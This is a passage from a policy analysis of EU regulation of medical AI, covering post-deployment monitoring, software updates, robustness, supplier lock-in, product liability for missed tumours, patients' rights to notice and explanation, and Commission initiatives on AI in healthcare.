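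Incident reporting is poorly suited to detecting drift. A program with 90% sensitivity misses one cancer in ten even when working normally, so a doctor who discovers a missed tumour can't tell whether the program's performance has changed. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* adds that hospitals report few problems with devices in general. Manufacturers must also report significant increases in less serious incidents, and the IVDR explicitly extends this to wrong test results. That rule is much better for detecting drift, but it only works if someone counts the errors.

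The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems from August 2028, unless legislators exempt medical devices before then. Manufacturers will have to collect performance data throughout a system's life. Hospitals will have to monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authority. Medical device manufacturers will mostly keep reporting incidents under device law, to limit double reporting.

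Even then, much of the cycle will remain voluntary. Neither law explicitly requires a hospital to link the program's results to later diagnoses, calculate its local sensitivity or share the findings with other hospitals. No independent body has to repeat the manufacturer's accuracy tests while the product is in use. The academies' tenth recommendation would change the present system considerably, because the company that sells a program now has the main duty to look for its faults.

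Professional bodies have tried to fill the gap. The Royal College of Radiologists gives British hospitals step-by-step guidance in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). The European Society of Radiology supports mandatory, standardised monitoring and, according to ReachMD's *Guiding the Future* (2025), also wants suppliers and hospitals to coordinate their reporting.

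American figures suggest that voluntary practice is patchy. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift.

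### Approving an update

When monitoring reveals a fault, the hospital usually can't repair the program itself. A hospital that alters a certified product in a way that could affect safety may take on the manufacturer's legal duties. The manufacturer can make small corrections under its own quality system, but it generally needs the notified body's agreement before making a significant change.

The AI Act has a faster route for systems that continue to learn. A company can describe planned changes in advance, and if the notified body accepts them in the original assessment, the company can make them later without a new one. The United States already uses such "predetermined change control plans", and the Commission's proposed revision of the device regulations would add them to EU device law. For the lung cancer program, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if sensitivity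 on a fixed set of test cases stays above 90% and false alarms don't increase. A change that let the program decide cases without a radiologist would still need a full assessment.

A comparison of two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography program, shows what such a test could reveal. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations:

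| Examinations with the highest risk score | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 117,709 examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| 737 cancers found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| 200 interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| 3,071 false alarms by radiologists | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The new version was better overall, but not for every patient. It raised 58 screen-detected cancers to the highest score, 10, and lowered 11 from it. Among interval cancers, it raised 23 and lowered 24. If a clinic used the scores as in the MASAI trial, where two radiologists read only the examinations scored 10, those 11 women would have had one reader instead of two. The clinic would also have had about 5% more examinations to read twice.

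The update still looks worthwhile, although the new version gives higher scores to radiologists' false alarms, which might make some of those mistakes harder to correct. The study used stored images from two centres with the same make of equipment, so a clinic with other scanners would need its own comparison. It would also need advance notice of updates, which is a good reason to require this in the contract.

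### Robust models and security

David Ríos Insua, from the academies' working group, told Europa Press that developers should choose the most robust models, not necessarily the simplest or easiest to install. He argues that a model that has to work in a hostile environment needs training on adverse situations so that it can keep functioning when they occur.

A robust model loses little accuracy when conditions get worse. Suppose one model is right in 92% of cases with clean images but only 75% with blurred ones, while another is right in 90% and 88%. If a fifth of a hospital's images are blurred, the second model is right more often overall (89.6% against 88.6%), even though it is less accurate on clean images. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* found a similar difference among breast ultrasound models, some of which lost little accuracy after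 an update to the imaging software while others lost more.

A formula that uses five reliable facts may be more robust than one that needs 50, because fewer facts can go missing and staff can check it more easily. A fair test would expose both formulas to the same blurred images, missing values and deliberate manipulation.

Attackers might steal patients' records, tamper with training data, or shut down the system and demand money. Ríos Insua wants developers to consider security from the start of the design. Hospitals can help by limiting who can change the software, keeping a tested earlier version, and practising how to work without the system. Monitoring for drift is only a partial defence, because an attacker could alter a few patients' results without changing the overall alarm rate.

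### Dependence on a single supplier

EASAC quotes Martí-Bonmatí warning health systems against depending on individual suppliers, and monitoring illustrates the risk. If only the supplier can read the logs, adjust the threshold or test a new version, the hospital has to rely on the supplier to reveal its own product's faults. A hospital with no alternative may also keep using a program it no longer trusts. The Mayo Clinic could retire its prostate algorithm easily because a replacement was already running.

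Hospitals have the most power to prevent this before they sign a contract, when they can negotiate three terms. Audit access would let the hospital, or an independent expert it chooses, see the logs and run its own test cases. Data export would give the hospital the results, software versions and staff corrections in a format that another program can read. Exit terms would set how long the supplier must support the product after notice, what help it must give with the move to another product and when it must delete patients' data.

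Contracts should also set how long the supplier keeps the logs. The AI Act's minimum of six months is too short for a breast screening service that wants to check for interval cancers. Short retention caused a smaller problem in a British test of a monitoring platform, which kept raw data for 30 days. The researchers collected one site's data too late to analyse its images or the programs' results.

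EU law makes it somewhat easier for hospitals to leave a supplier. Under the Data Act, customers of cloud services have had a right to switch provider and take their data with them since September 2025, and from January 2027 providers may not charge for switching. This right probably covers many AI programs that run in the cloud, but not those installed on a hospital's own computers. It also doesn't give the hospital the model itself, so the hospital would still have to buy and test a replacement. Keeping a second supplier ready makes switching easier, but it means paying for two systems and training staff on both.

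### What small hospitals can afford

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes the British test of a monitoring service from Newton's Tree, one of the companies in the UK's AI Airlock. The researchers ran two commercial chest X-ray programs on 1,462 stored images at two NHS trusts. Each trust processed its own images and shared only summary results. FAMOS checked for unusual images, lasting changes in how often the programs reported each finding, and changes in how often staff agreed with the programs.

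At one trust, agreement rose from about 70% to just over 80% in ten sessions. Staff could have learned when to trust the programs or stopped checking properly, and the researchers had no confirmed diagnoses to tell which. They also note that some of the few changes they detected in the programs' output may be due to chance. The test therefore shows that hospitals can share monitoring without sharing patients' records, but not that it prevents harm. The researchers, several of whom work for Newton's Tree, didn't measure the service's cost.

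Cost is a serious obstacle to monitoring. Luis and colleagues note that many hospitals lack the computer systems, specialists and money for it. A small hospital has to pay for much of the same equipment and expertise as a large one, but it spreads the cost over fewer patients and learns less from monitoring them.

Manual audits can reveal a disastrous failure but not a moderate decline in a program's performance. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists recheck a random sample of the images that a program classifies as normal. In the lung cancer example, rechecking 300 images at two minutes each would take ten hours, and the sample would contain less than one missed cancer on average, whether the program's sensitivity was 90% or 80%.

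Dividing the work between hospitals and a regional or national centre makes more sense. A small hospital can count results, watch the alarm rate and tell the supplier when it buys a scanner. The software can partly automate these tasks. The centre can link results to cancer registries, pool the cases and test each new version. This would also fit the academies' call for independence, provided suppliers don't control the centre. Governments could fund the centre from a fee on each product sold, though suppliers would probably pass some of that on to hospitals.

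Until such centres exist, small hospitals should be most cautious about programs that decide cases without a clinician. A radiologist who still reads every image independently can catch some errors that the hospital has too few cases to detect statistically.

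## Liability, explanations and patients' rights

A radiologist who reads every image will still miss some of the tumours that the software misses. In their eighth recommendation, the academies ask policymakers to require participatory design, clear communication, notice when AI is in use and accessible recourse. In EASAC's launch announcement, Martí-Bonmatí adds that patients need "meaningful explanations" and that liability must be clear. He doesn't specify who should be liable, and a rule that always held the doctor liable would also be clear.

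Patient participation is most useful for choices that depend on people's priorities. A developer who sets a program's threshold is deciding how many needless biopsies are acceptable for each extra cancer found, and patients have as much right to an opinion on that as engineers do. Patients could also check whether a notice about AI makes sense to someone waiting for a diagnosis, but they can't tell whether the labels in the training data are right. According to UNRIC, WHO/Europe warns that people may reject systems developed without meaningful public input, however sophisticated the technology.

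Recourse can mean correcting a mistake or compensating the patient for it, and compensation is more complicated. For a patient who doubts a normal result, a second reading of the scan within a week is more useful than a lawsuit three years later. A hospital could offer this without any change in the law.

### A tumour that the software and the radiologist both missed

Suppose a woman with a persistent cough has a chest X-ray. The hospital's program marks nothing, and the radiologist reports the image as normal. Fourteen months later another doctor diagnoses lung cancer, and specialists who look back at the first image can see the tumour. She has three possible claims:

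| Claim against | What she normally has to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The program was defective and the defect harmed her | A sound program also misses some tumours |
| Hospital | It chose, ran or supervised the program carelessly, or it answers for the radiologist's mistake | The evidence is inside the hospital |
| Radiologist | A reasonably careful radiologist would have seen the tumour | Tumours are easier to see in hindsight |

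The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, covers claims against manufacturers over products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May.) A program first sold in 2025 generally stays under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

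The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software as a product. The manufacturer is liable without fault, so a patient who sues doesn't have to show that the company was careless, but does have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed tumour doesn't by itself prove that a program is defective, because no program finds every tumour. But when a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also take into account any failure to prevent it. A smoke alarm that doesn't go off in a fire is a clear example, but it's an open question whether courts will treat an aid for radiologists the same way.

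Figures from other patients would help her more. Suppose the instructions give a sensitivity of 90% for tumours of this size, but the company's records show 75%. The program then misses 25 such tumours in every 100 instead of ten, so the shortfall accounts for 15 of the 25 misses, or 60%. If the true sensitivity were 85%, the shortfall would account for only five of 15 misses, and the company could argue that even a sound program would probably have missed her tumour.

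### Getting the evidence

The woman is unlikely to have such figures when she starts her claim. Once she has presented enough facts to make it plausible, the court must be able to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, since it might otherwise be a file of several million model settings.

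The directive also eases the burden of proof through presumptions, which the company may try to rebut:

| What has happened | What the court presumes | How it might apply to the X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | It withholds its test results |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The company skipped a required test |
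| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | A defect | The program crashed and labelled every image normal |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | A causal link | A program that overlooks tumours delayed a cancer diagnosis |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | Nobody can explain the miss, but the program misses far more tumours than stated |

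The dispute over Annex I matters to patients because of the presumption about safety rules. If the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to medical devices, a company's breach of its data or logging duties could help a patient prove a defect. Patients would lose this means of proof if legislators exempted devices without writing equivalent duties into device law.

Disclosure covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so if the hospital holds the logs and the woman sues only the manufacturer, she has to rely on national procedure to get them. After 14 months the hospital may also have legally deleted them, because the AI Act's minimum retention period is six months.

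If she proves her case, the company has few ways to avoid paying her in full. It can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the radiologist, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. It can't limit its liability to her by contract, or avoid it because the defect arrived in an update it controlled. It may be able to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence looks weak for a program that works badly on older scanners or for one group of patients, since a suitable test would have revealed the problem.

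### Claims against the hospital and the radiologist

The directive leaves these claims to national law. In many countries the woman would sue the hospital as the radiologist's employer, not the radiologist personally. The hospital might itself be at fault if it bought the program without testing it locally, ignored the supplier's instructions or gave staff too little time to check. If the hospital substantially modified the program before putting it to use, it could count as a manufacturer.

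Relying on the software won't normally excuse a radiologist who misses a tumour, despite the evidence on automation bias. According to UNRIC's summary of WHO/Europe's findings, doctors who use such software are still legally and ethically responsible for their decisions, even if they don't fully understand how it works. But a patient's negligence claim against the radiologist fails if most careful radiologists would also have missed the tumour.

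Proving that the delay caused harm can be just as difficult. Suppose 60 in 100 patients like her survive if doctors find the cancer at the first X-ray, and 30 survive if they find it 14 months later. Of the 70 who die after a late diagnosis, 30 would have lived if diagnosed earlier, so the chance that the delay caused any one death is 43%. A court that asks whether the delay more likely than not caused her death would reject her family's claim. French courts can instead award partial compensation for the lost chance, and German law reverses the burden of proof if the doctor made a gross error.

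Sweden, Denmark and Finland offer a simpler route through patient insurance schemes, which compensate many avoidable injuries without a finding of fault. The directive also lets governments set up compensation schemes for cases where no liable company can pay. A scheme like Sweden's probably comes closest to the academies' "accessible recourse", because patients can apply without first working out whether the software or the radiologist was to blame.

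### How many countries have adopted the new rules

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most started late. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. More may have finished since, because Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December.

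If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a patient there can't simply rely on the directive against a company, because directives bind governments. Judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this may not allow them to create a presumption.

National laws will also differ after adoption. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, note that each country decides whether to compensate pain and suffering. Finland's draft omits the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany, Sweden and several others keep it. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden also use less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" test, so patients there might obtain that presumption more easily. A patient whose tumour was missed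 could therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The revised directive doesn't help patients prove that a hospital or doctor was at fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. According to a Council of the EU text, it would have set common rules on disclosure of information and the burden of proof when someone's fault led an AI system to cause damage.

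The woman with the missed tumour probably lost little. The proposal's preamble excluded harm from a person's own assessment when AI had only given advice, on the grounds that such a mistake is no harder to trace than any other. The radiologist looked at the X-ray, so ordinary negligence rules would have applied anyway.

The directive's withdrawal matters more where software reports low-risk scans on its own. Under the directive, a patient could have asked a court to order the hospital to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If she proved that the hospital had neglected its duties, the court could have presumed that this caused the wrong result. Without the directive, she depends on her national law.

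Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal on 22 October 2026. Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for the withdrawal, citing "a big reluctance by the Council" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He also argued that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

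Both sides overstated their case. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. But the revised directive already treats faulty software much like a faulty charger, and people still lack help with claims against those who use the software. The weakness in Kokalari's reply is that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating the person it harmed, as Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the Act, had pointed out in an earlier interview.

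### Who has a right to know that AI was used

A patient who doesn't know that a program examined her X-ray won't think of suing the program's manufacturer. Two provisions of the AI Act appear to entitle her to that information. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers, in paragraph 11, to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

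Both apply only to systems listed in Annex III. Most AI medical devices are high-risk through Article 6(1) and Annex I instead, so neither provision covers them. The health uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* mainly concern access to care, insurance and emergencies. Examples from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk lead to some odd results:

| System | Must someone tell the patient about the AI? | Right to an explanation under Article 86? |
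|---|---|---|
| Checks who is eligible for a mammogram invitation | Yes | Yes, if the decision significantly affects her |
| Orders the queue in an emergency department without assessing patients clinically | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Reads the mammogram | No | No |
| Discusses symptoms with patients as a chatbot | Yes, under Article 50 | Usually not |

A woman would therefore have a right to know that AI helped decide whether to invite her for screening, but not that AI read her mammogram.

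Some medical devices, such as mental health apps that read facial expressions, also fall under Annex III, according to Taylor Wessing's *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?*. But some tools used for a listed purpose are exempt because they do only a narrow procedural task. One of the Service Desk's examples is a program that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that organisations could misuse such exemptions and then wouldn't have to explain their systems to the people affected.

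The notice duty in Article 26 starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. It is less clear when the right to explanation takes effect. The original Act set the date at 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk rules that the right depends on. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) confirms that the duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI did begin on 2 August 2026.

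Device law adds little for hospital patients. *Aligning XAI with EU Regulations for Smart Biomedical Devices* (2024) says that a device's instructions must cover several topics, including its purpose, residual risks and performance, and must use simpler language if the users are laypeople. A person who checks a mole with an app on her own phone gets these instructions, but when a hospital runs the software, they go to its staff.

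### What data protection law adds

The GDPR covers any software that processes personal data, whatever its risk class. It requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences of automated decision-making. Article 22 also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can generally ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

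These rights are of limited use to the woman with the missed tumour, because a radiologist made the final decision. But the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "decision" broadly. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. A patient could argue by analogy that a program makes the decision when a radiologist almost always follows it. That argument might fail, and *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* considers it still uncertain how far Article 22 applies to automated medical decisions.

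Lawyers also disagree about whether the GDPR creates a right to an explanation. Only Recital 71 mentions one explicitly, and recitals aren't binding. Selbst and Powles replied in 2017 that the binding rights together require explanation in practice, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The Court moved towards their view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), another credit case. It held that a person can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula isn't enough.

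For now, patients' right to access their own data may be the most practical of these rights. The Court held in another 2023 ruling that patients can get a first copy of their medical records free of charge and without giving a reason, even if they plan to sue. If the hospital stored the program's result with the X-ray, the copy should show that AI was used and what the result was.

### Explanations a patient can use

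Academia Europaea lists explainability among the subjects the working group analysed. A technical explanation describes how a model reached its output. For an image, it's often a heat map that colours the areas that most influenced the result. For a risk score, it may be a list of the facts that raised or lowered the patient's score.

Such an explanation might help a developer discover that a model is relying on a pacemaker instead of the lungs, but it would do little for the woman with the missed tumour. A heat map of her X-ray might show that the edge of her heart most influenced the model's output, which doesn't tell her why the model missed the tumour or what to do next. Healthcare in Europe's *Between AI law and patient reality* reports that even experienced clinicians often can't give an answer that is both technically accurate and useful to the patient.

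A much simpler message would have helped her on the day of the X-ray: "A radiologist and a computer program checked your image and found no sign of cancer. This check misses some cancers, so come back if your cough lasts another three weeks." A hospital can write that without knowing how the model works. She would have known that AI was involved and had a reason to return before 14 months had passed.

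The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users, who are mainly clinicians, to interpret their output. It doesn't specify which kind of explanation is necessary, and *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* notes that it doesn't set a specific level of explainability either.

Experiments give only modest support to technical explanations. In a trial that Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023, 457 American clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI, and a program's predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when heat maps explained the predictions. When the researchers deliberately biased the program, accuracy fell by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. So the explanations didn't reliably help clinicians notice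 that the program was wrong.

The trial didn't measure patients' trust, and more trust isn't always better. An explanation that makes a wrong result more convincing does harm.

A stronger argument for a right to explanation is that people can hardly challenge a decision without knowing how it was reached, a view quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. The argument is convincing for decisions about eligibility. If an authority refuses a woman home care, she needs to know which rule or fact counted against her. A scan is different because another radiologist can read it without any explanation from the software.

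That difference is some excuse for limiting the AI Act's right to explanation to Annex III, but it doesn't justify the lack of a duty to tell patients that a program was involved. A patient needs to know this before she can request the program's output, and the hospital could tell her in one sentence of a letter. Extending Article 26(11) to medical devices would be a simple way to carry out much of Recommendation 8, provided devices stay under the AI Act's deployer rules.

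### Does liability discourage hospitals from using AI?

Companies fear that strict liability will make medical AI too expensive to sell, especially for small developers. Suppose a program reads 100,000 X-rays a year and misses 50 of the 500 that show cancer. If every affected patient sued and courts treated each miss as a defect worth €100,000, the company would need to charge an extra €50 per X-ray to cover the claims. Few hospitals would pay that, and patients might lose a program that finds cancers their doctors overlook.

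If courts found a defect in only two of the 50 cases, the cost would be €2 per X-ray. An insurer that can't predict how courts will rule may set its premium close to the higher cost or refuse to insure the company. Unclear liability can therefore discourage adoption as much as strict liability does.

A radiologist who follows a wrong result from AI software may be negligent, and one who overrules a correct alarm leaves a record in its logs. A radiologist who doesn't know how a court would judge either choice may order an unnecessary CT scan to protect herself, or avoid the software.

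WHO/Europe's 2025 survey, which included countries outside the EU, supports the concern about uncertainty. Only four of 50 countries (8%) had liability standards for AI in health, while 43 (86%) named legal uncertainty as a barrier to adoption. Governments reported these answers themselves, and "legal uncertainty" covers data protection and device rules as well as liability. Patients in countries without AI-specific standards can still seek a remedy under ordinary negligence and product liability law, but few governments had told hospitals how those laws would work when software contributes to a mistake.

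The revised directive should reduce uncertainty for manufacturers, but not for hospitals and doctors, once every country has adopted it. The Commission must evaluate it by 9 December 2030 and report on its costs, benefits and the availability of insurance. Member states must also publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, so insurers should eventually see whether judges treat a missed tumour as a product defect.

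## The Commission's plans and other bodies' proposals

The academies want to influence "the upcoming EU initiative on AI in Healthcare", as EASAC calls it in its launch announcement. EASAC doesn't say there what the initiative will contain, including whether it will bring the clearer liability rules that hospitals might hope for.

EASAC probably meant a promise that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had made two weeks earlier. In her annual State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, she said AI could improve healthcare but must never replace doctors, according to Euronews' *AI in health must be done in a 'European way'* (2026). The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of her plans, includes a promise of "game changing initiatives" in November for health, transport, agri-food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. It lists governments,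 members of the European Parliament, industry and entrepreneurs as possible participants, but not doctors or patients.

Since at least June, the Commission had been seeking views on the benefits of AI in health and pharmaceuticals and the barriers to its use, according to *European Commission launches public consultation on the use of AI* (2026).

The September summary gives no legal form or budget for the initiatives. The Commission's letter of intent, which lists its new plans for the coming year, has no item on AI in healthcare. This suggests that the Commission doesn't intend to propose a separate law on medical AI in 2027, though it may have left the initiatives out because they were due so soon. The EU's next long-term budget starts on 1 January 2028, so a large new programme would probably have to wait until then or take money from existing ones.

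### The November blueprint

On 30 November, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, gave von der Leyen a report, "Europe's industrial AI opportunity". The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) describes it as a non-binding roadmap, so it creates no duties for hospitals or companies. The report is probably the promised follow-up. Kostaki's *Η φον ντερ Λάιεν παρέλαβε το Blueprint για τη βιομηχανική Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that it proposes ten "game-changing" initiatives by 2030, the same phrase as in September, with concrete steps within 12 months.

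The Commission wants to speed up AI adoption in healthcare, among other sectors, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026). Von der Leyen called for faster use of AI in factories, hospitals and farms (Anadolu Ajansı's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*). By early December there was no sign of a draft law specifically on AI in healthcare.

Snabe thinks Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). That period ends between late November 2027 and late May 2028, counting from the day he presented the blueprint. The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices start in August 2028, and most of the European Health Data Space's rules on research data start in March 2029. Hospitals that followed his timetable would therefore buy much of their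 AI before either set of rules could help them check it.

The blueprint's aim of moving from research to use "in months rather than years" is realistic for products whose effects appear within weeks, but not for cancer screening, however urgent the competition with China is.

### What the Commission already does

The Commission's health department runs a group of projects called AICare@EU. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* presents them as a response to the slow adoption of AI in clinical practice. The projects include a study of the obstacles to adoption, a funding call to support it, the SHAIPED project on data access, and cooperation with the OECD and WHO/Europe.

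In October 2025 the Commission added a broader plan, the Apply AI Strategy, which covers 11 sectors. In January 2026 officials explained its four health "flagships" to national governments in the presentation *Apply AI Strategy* (2026): a network of screening centres that use AI, a network of experts, a drug discovery challenge, and measures to bring medical devices to market faster without compromising safety. The disputed reform of device law serves the aim of the last flagship.

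The screening centres will use AI to prevent or detect cancer and cardiovascular disease. They will also evaluate the software locally and monitor it after deployment. The Commission wants to cover every member state by the end of 2029 and to help underserved areas in particular (European Commission, *AI for better health*). The network met for the second time on 28 October 2026 (European Commission, *Second meeting of the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres*, 2026).

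This is the closest of the Commission's projects to what the academies want, because the same centres would use AI and produce evidence about it. According to the presentation, however, the centres will evaluate "real-world performance", which could mean accuracy alone. To measure net benefit, they would need a comparison group, which they could create, for example, by introducing the software at randomly chosen sites first. The 2029 target is also a number of countries, so the Commission could meet it without showing that patients benefited.

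The expert network begins with COMPASS-AI, a project focused on cancer and remote areas. The Commission announced it in *Commission launches flagship initiative to increase use of AI in healthcare* (2025). The project's members will write best-practice guidelines, map where European hospitals use AI, and form working groups on subjects such as local testing and monitoring. Part of Recommendation 2 is therefore already under way. The academies also want EU guidelines to cover cost-effectiveness and environmental impact, neither of which the January presentation mentions.

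Funding for clinical pilots is modest. The presentation lists €14.4 million for AI in medical imaging and €9 million for image screening in places with few resources. Together, these come to less than €0.9 million per member state. By comparison, the EU is putting over €700 million into generative AI across all sectors, according to the European Commission's overview of its digital health programmes. It has also launched 19 "AI Factories", which give smaller companies access to supercomputers for building models, and 17 of them cover healthcare. Hospitals that want to know whether a finished product helps their patients need statisticians and well-linked records more than supercomputers.

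### What other bodies propose

Two consultancies, PwC and Open Evidence, wrote the European Commission's *Study on the deployment of AI in healthcare* (2025). They looked for obstacles in four areas: technology and data, law, organisation and business, and social attitudes. Simmons & Simmons reports that many doctors and patients doubt the accuracy of AI-based decisions, and that health professionals fear for their relationship with patients. The consultancies propose common European data standards and centres of excellence for AI in healthcare. The study expresses their views and doesn't bind the Commission.

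The OECD chapter that proposes central testing and a register of products also aims to increase uptake of AI. It covers diagnostics and imaging, healthcare operations, and drug discovery, using literature reviews and expert interviews. It assesses each area's potential for competitiveness, which isn't part of the academies' test of added value.

The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) represents national medical associations. CPME (2024) deals mainly with AI that supports clinical decisions and welcomes the Commission's decision to study deployment. CPME's president, Christiaan Keijzer, complains about products that don't connect to hospital systems, which means staff have to type the same information several times. According to ICT&health's *European doctors call for tighter rules for AI in healthcare*, doctors also struggle to trust systems they can't understand and worry about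 sharing patients' data.

The European Patients' Forum (EPF) represents nearly 80 patient organisations. In the subtitle of its position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (EPF, 2023), it calls for responsible implementation and "co-design", in which patients help shape a system from the start.

The table compares what these proposals ask for or imply.

| | EASAC and FEAM | Commission study | OECD | CPME | EPF |
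|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle | AI spreads faster than health systems can evaluate it | Problems with data, law, organisation and attitudes | Data governance, staff readiness and poorly aligned rules | Tools that fit badly into daily work and are hard to understand | Systems designed without patients |
| Evidence demanded | Net benefit before and after deployment | Added value over existing methods, which is mostly missing | Central tests on outside data | Results that doctors can understand and trust | Patients' own experience |
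| New rules or better use of existing ones | Both | Mainly common standards | Better-aligned rules and a new register | Tighter rules, in ICT&health's words | Co-design, which current law doesn't require |
| Main cost implied | Evaluation, training, infrastructure and research | Introducing AI and paying for its use | Running the tests and the register | Connecting AI to record systems | Involving patients in design |
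| Who would act | "Policymakers" | EU bodies and centres of excellence | EU bodies | Developers and hospitals | Developers, with patients |

The proposals have a lot in common, but they give different priority to the lack of evidence on AI's added value. The Commission's consultants treated it as one of many reasons for slow uptake, while the academies consider it the first problem to solve. A policymaker who follows the consultants could deal with data standards and payment before evaluation.

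### Slow adoption or weak evaluation?

The best argument for faster adoption is that delay also harms patients. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard screening. If a country that screens a million women a year got the same result, each year without the software would leave about 1,400 cancers undetected at screening. Some would have been harmless, but others would become harder to treat. ICT&health's *Europe moves to accelerate AI adoption in healthcare* reports that von der Leyen used breast screening as an example in her speech. It was a good choice because large trials have already tested AI-supported screening.

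Supporters of faster adoption can also point out that hospitals accept many other changes, such as a new rota or record system, without a randomised trial. Requiring a trial for every AI product would hold software to a stricter standard than the methods it replaces, some of which also have little evidence behind them.

The academies argue that AI's value depends on how each system is built, validated and governed. Success in mammography is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot or a program that predicts sepsis will work. The Commission's health pages list early detection of sepsis among AI's practical applications, yet the widely used American sepsis model missed most cases. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the quality of evidence varies for symptom checkers, emergency triage software and tools that write up consultations, even as they enter regular use.

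Widespread adoption also makes a product harder to evaluate. Once every hospital uses it, no comparison group remains, and managers who have signed a contract and retrained their staff have reasons not to look for evidence that it works poorly. Agence Europe's *WHO Europe calls for urgent strengthening of safeguards* reports a related warning from WHO/Europe that AI is spreading "without the basic legal safety nets needed" to protect patients and health workers.

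Much of the disagreement comes down to how likely a product is to work before anyone has tested it properly. Suppose a product would help 100 patients a year if it works and harm 50 a year if it doesn't, and a one-year trial would settle the question. A country could introduce it everywhere and never test it, run a small trial first, or give it to a random half of hospitals for a year and then decide. Over five years, the expected number of patients helped, minus those harmed, would be:

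| Chance that the product works | Introduce everywhere | Small trial first | Random half first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 240 | 260 |
| 90% | 425 | 360 | about 403 |

For example, if the product has a 60% chance of working, immediate use brings an expected gain of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 patients a year, or 200 over five years. Testing first loses a year of use but avoids the harm if the product fails, so the expected gain is 4 × 0.6 × 100 = 240. The random half that uses the product during the test year adds another 20.

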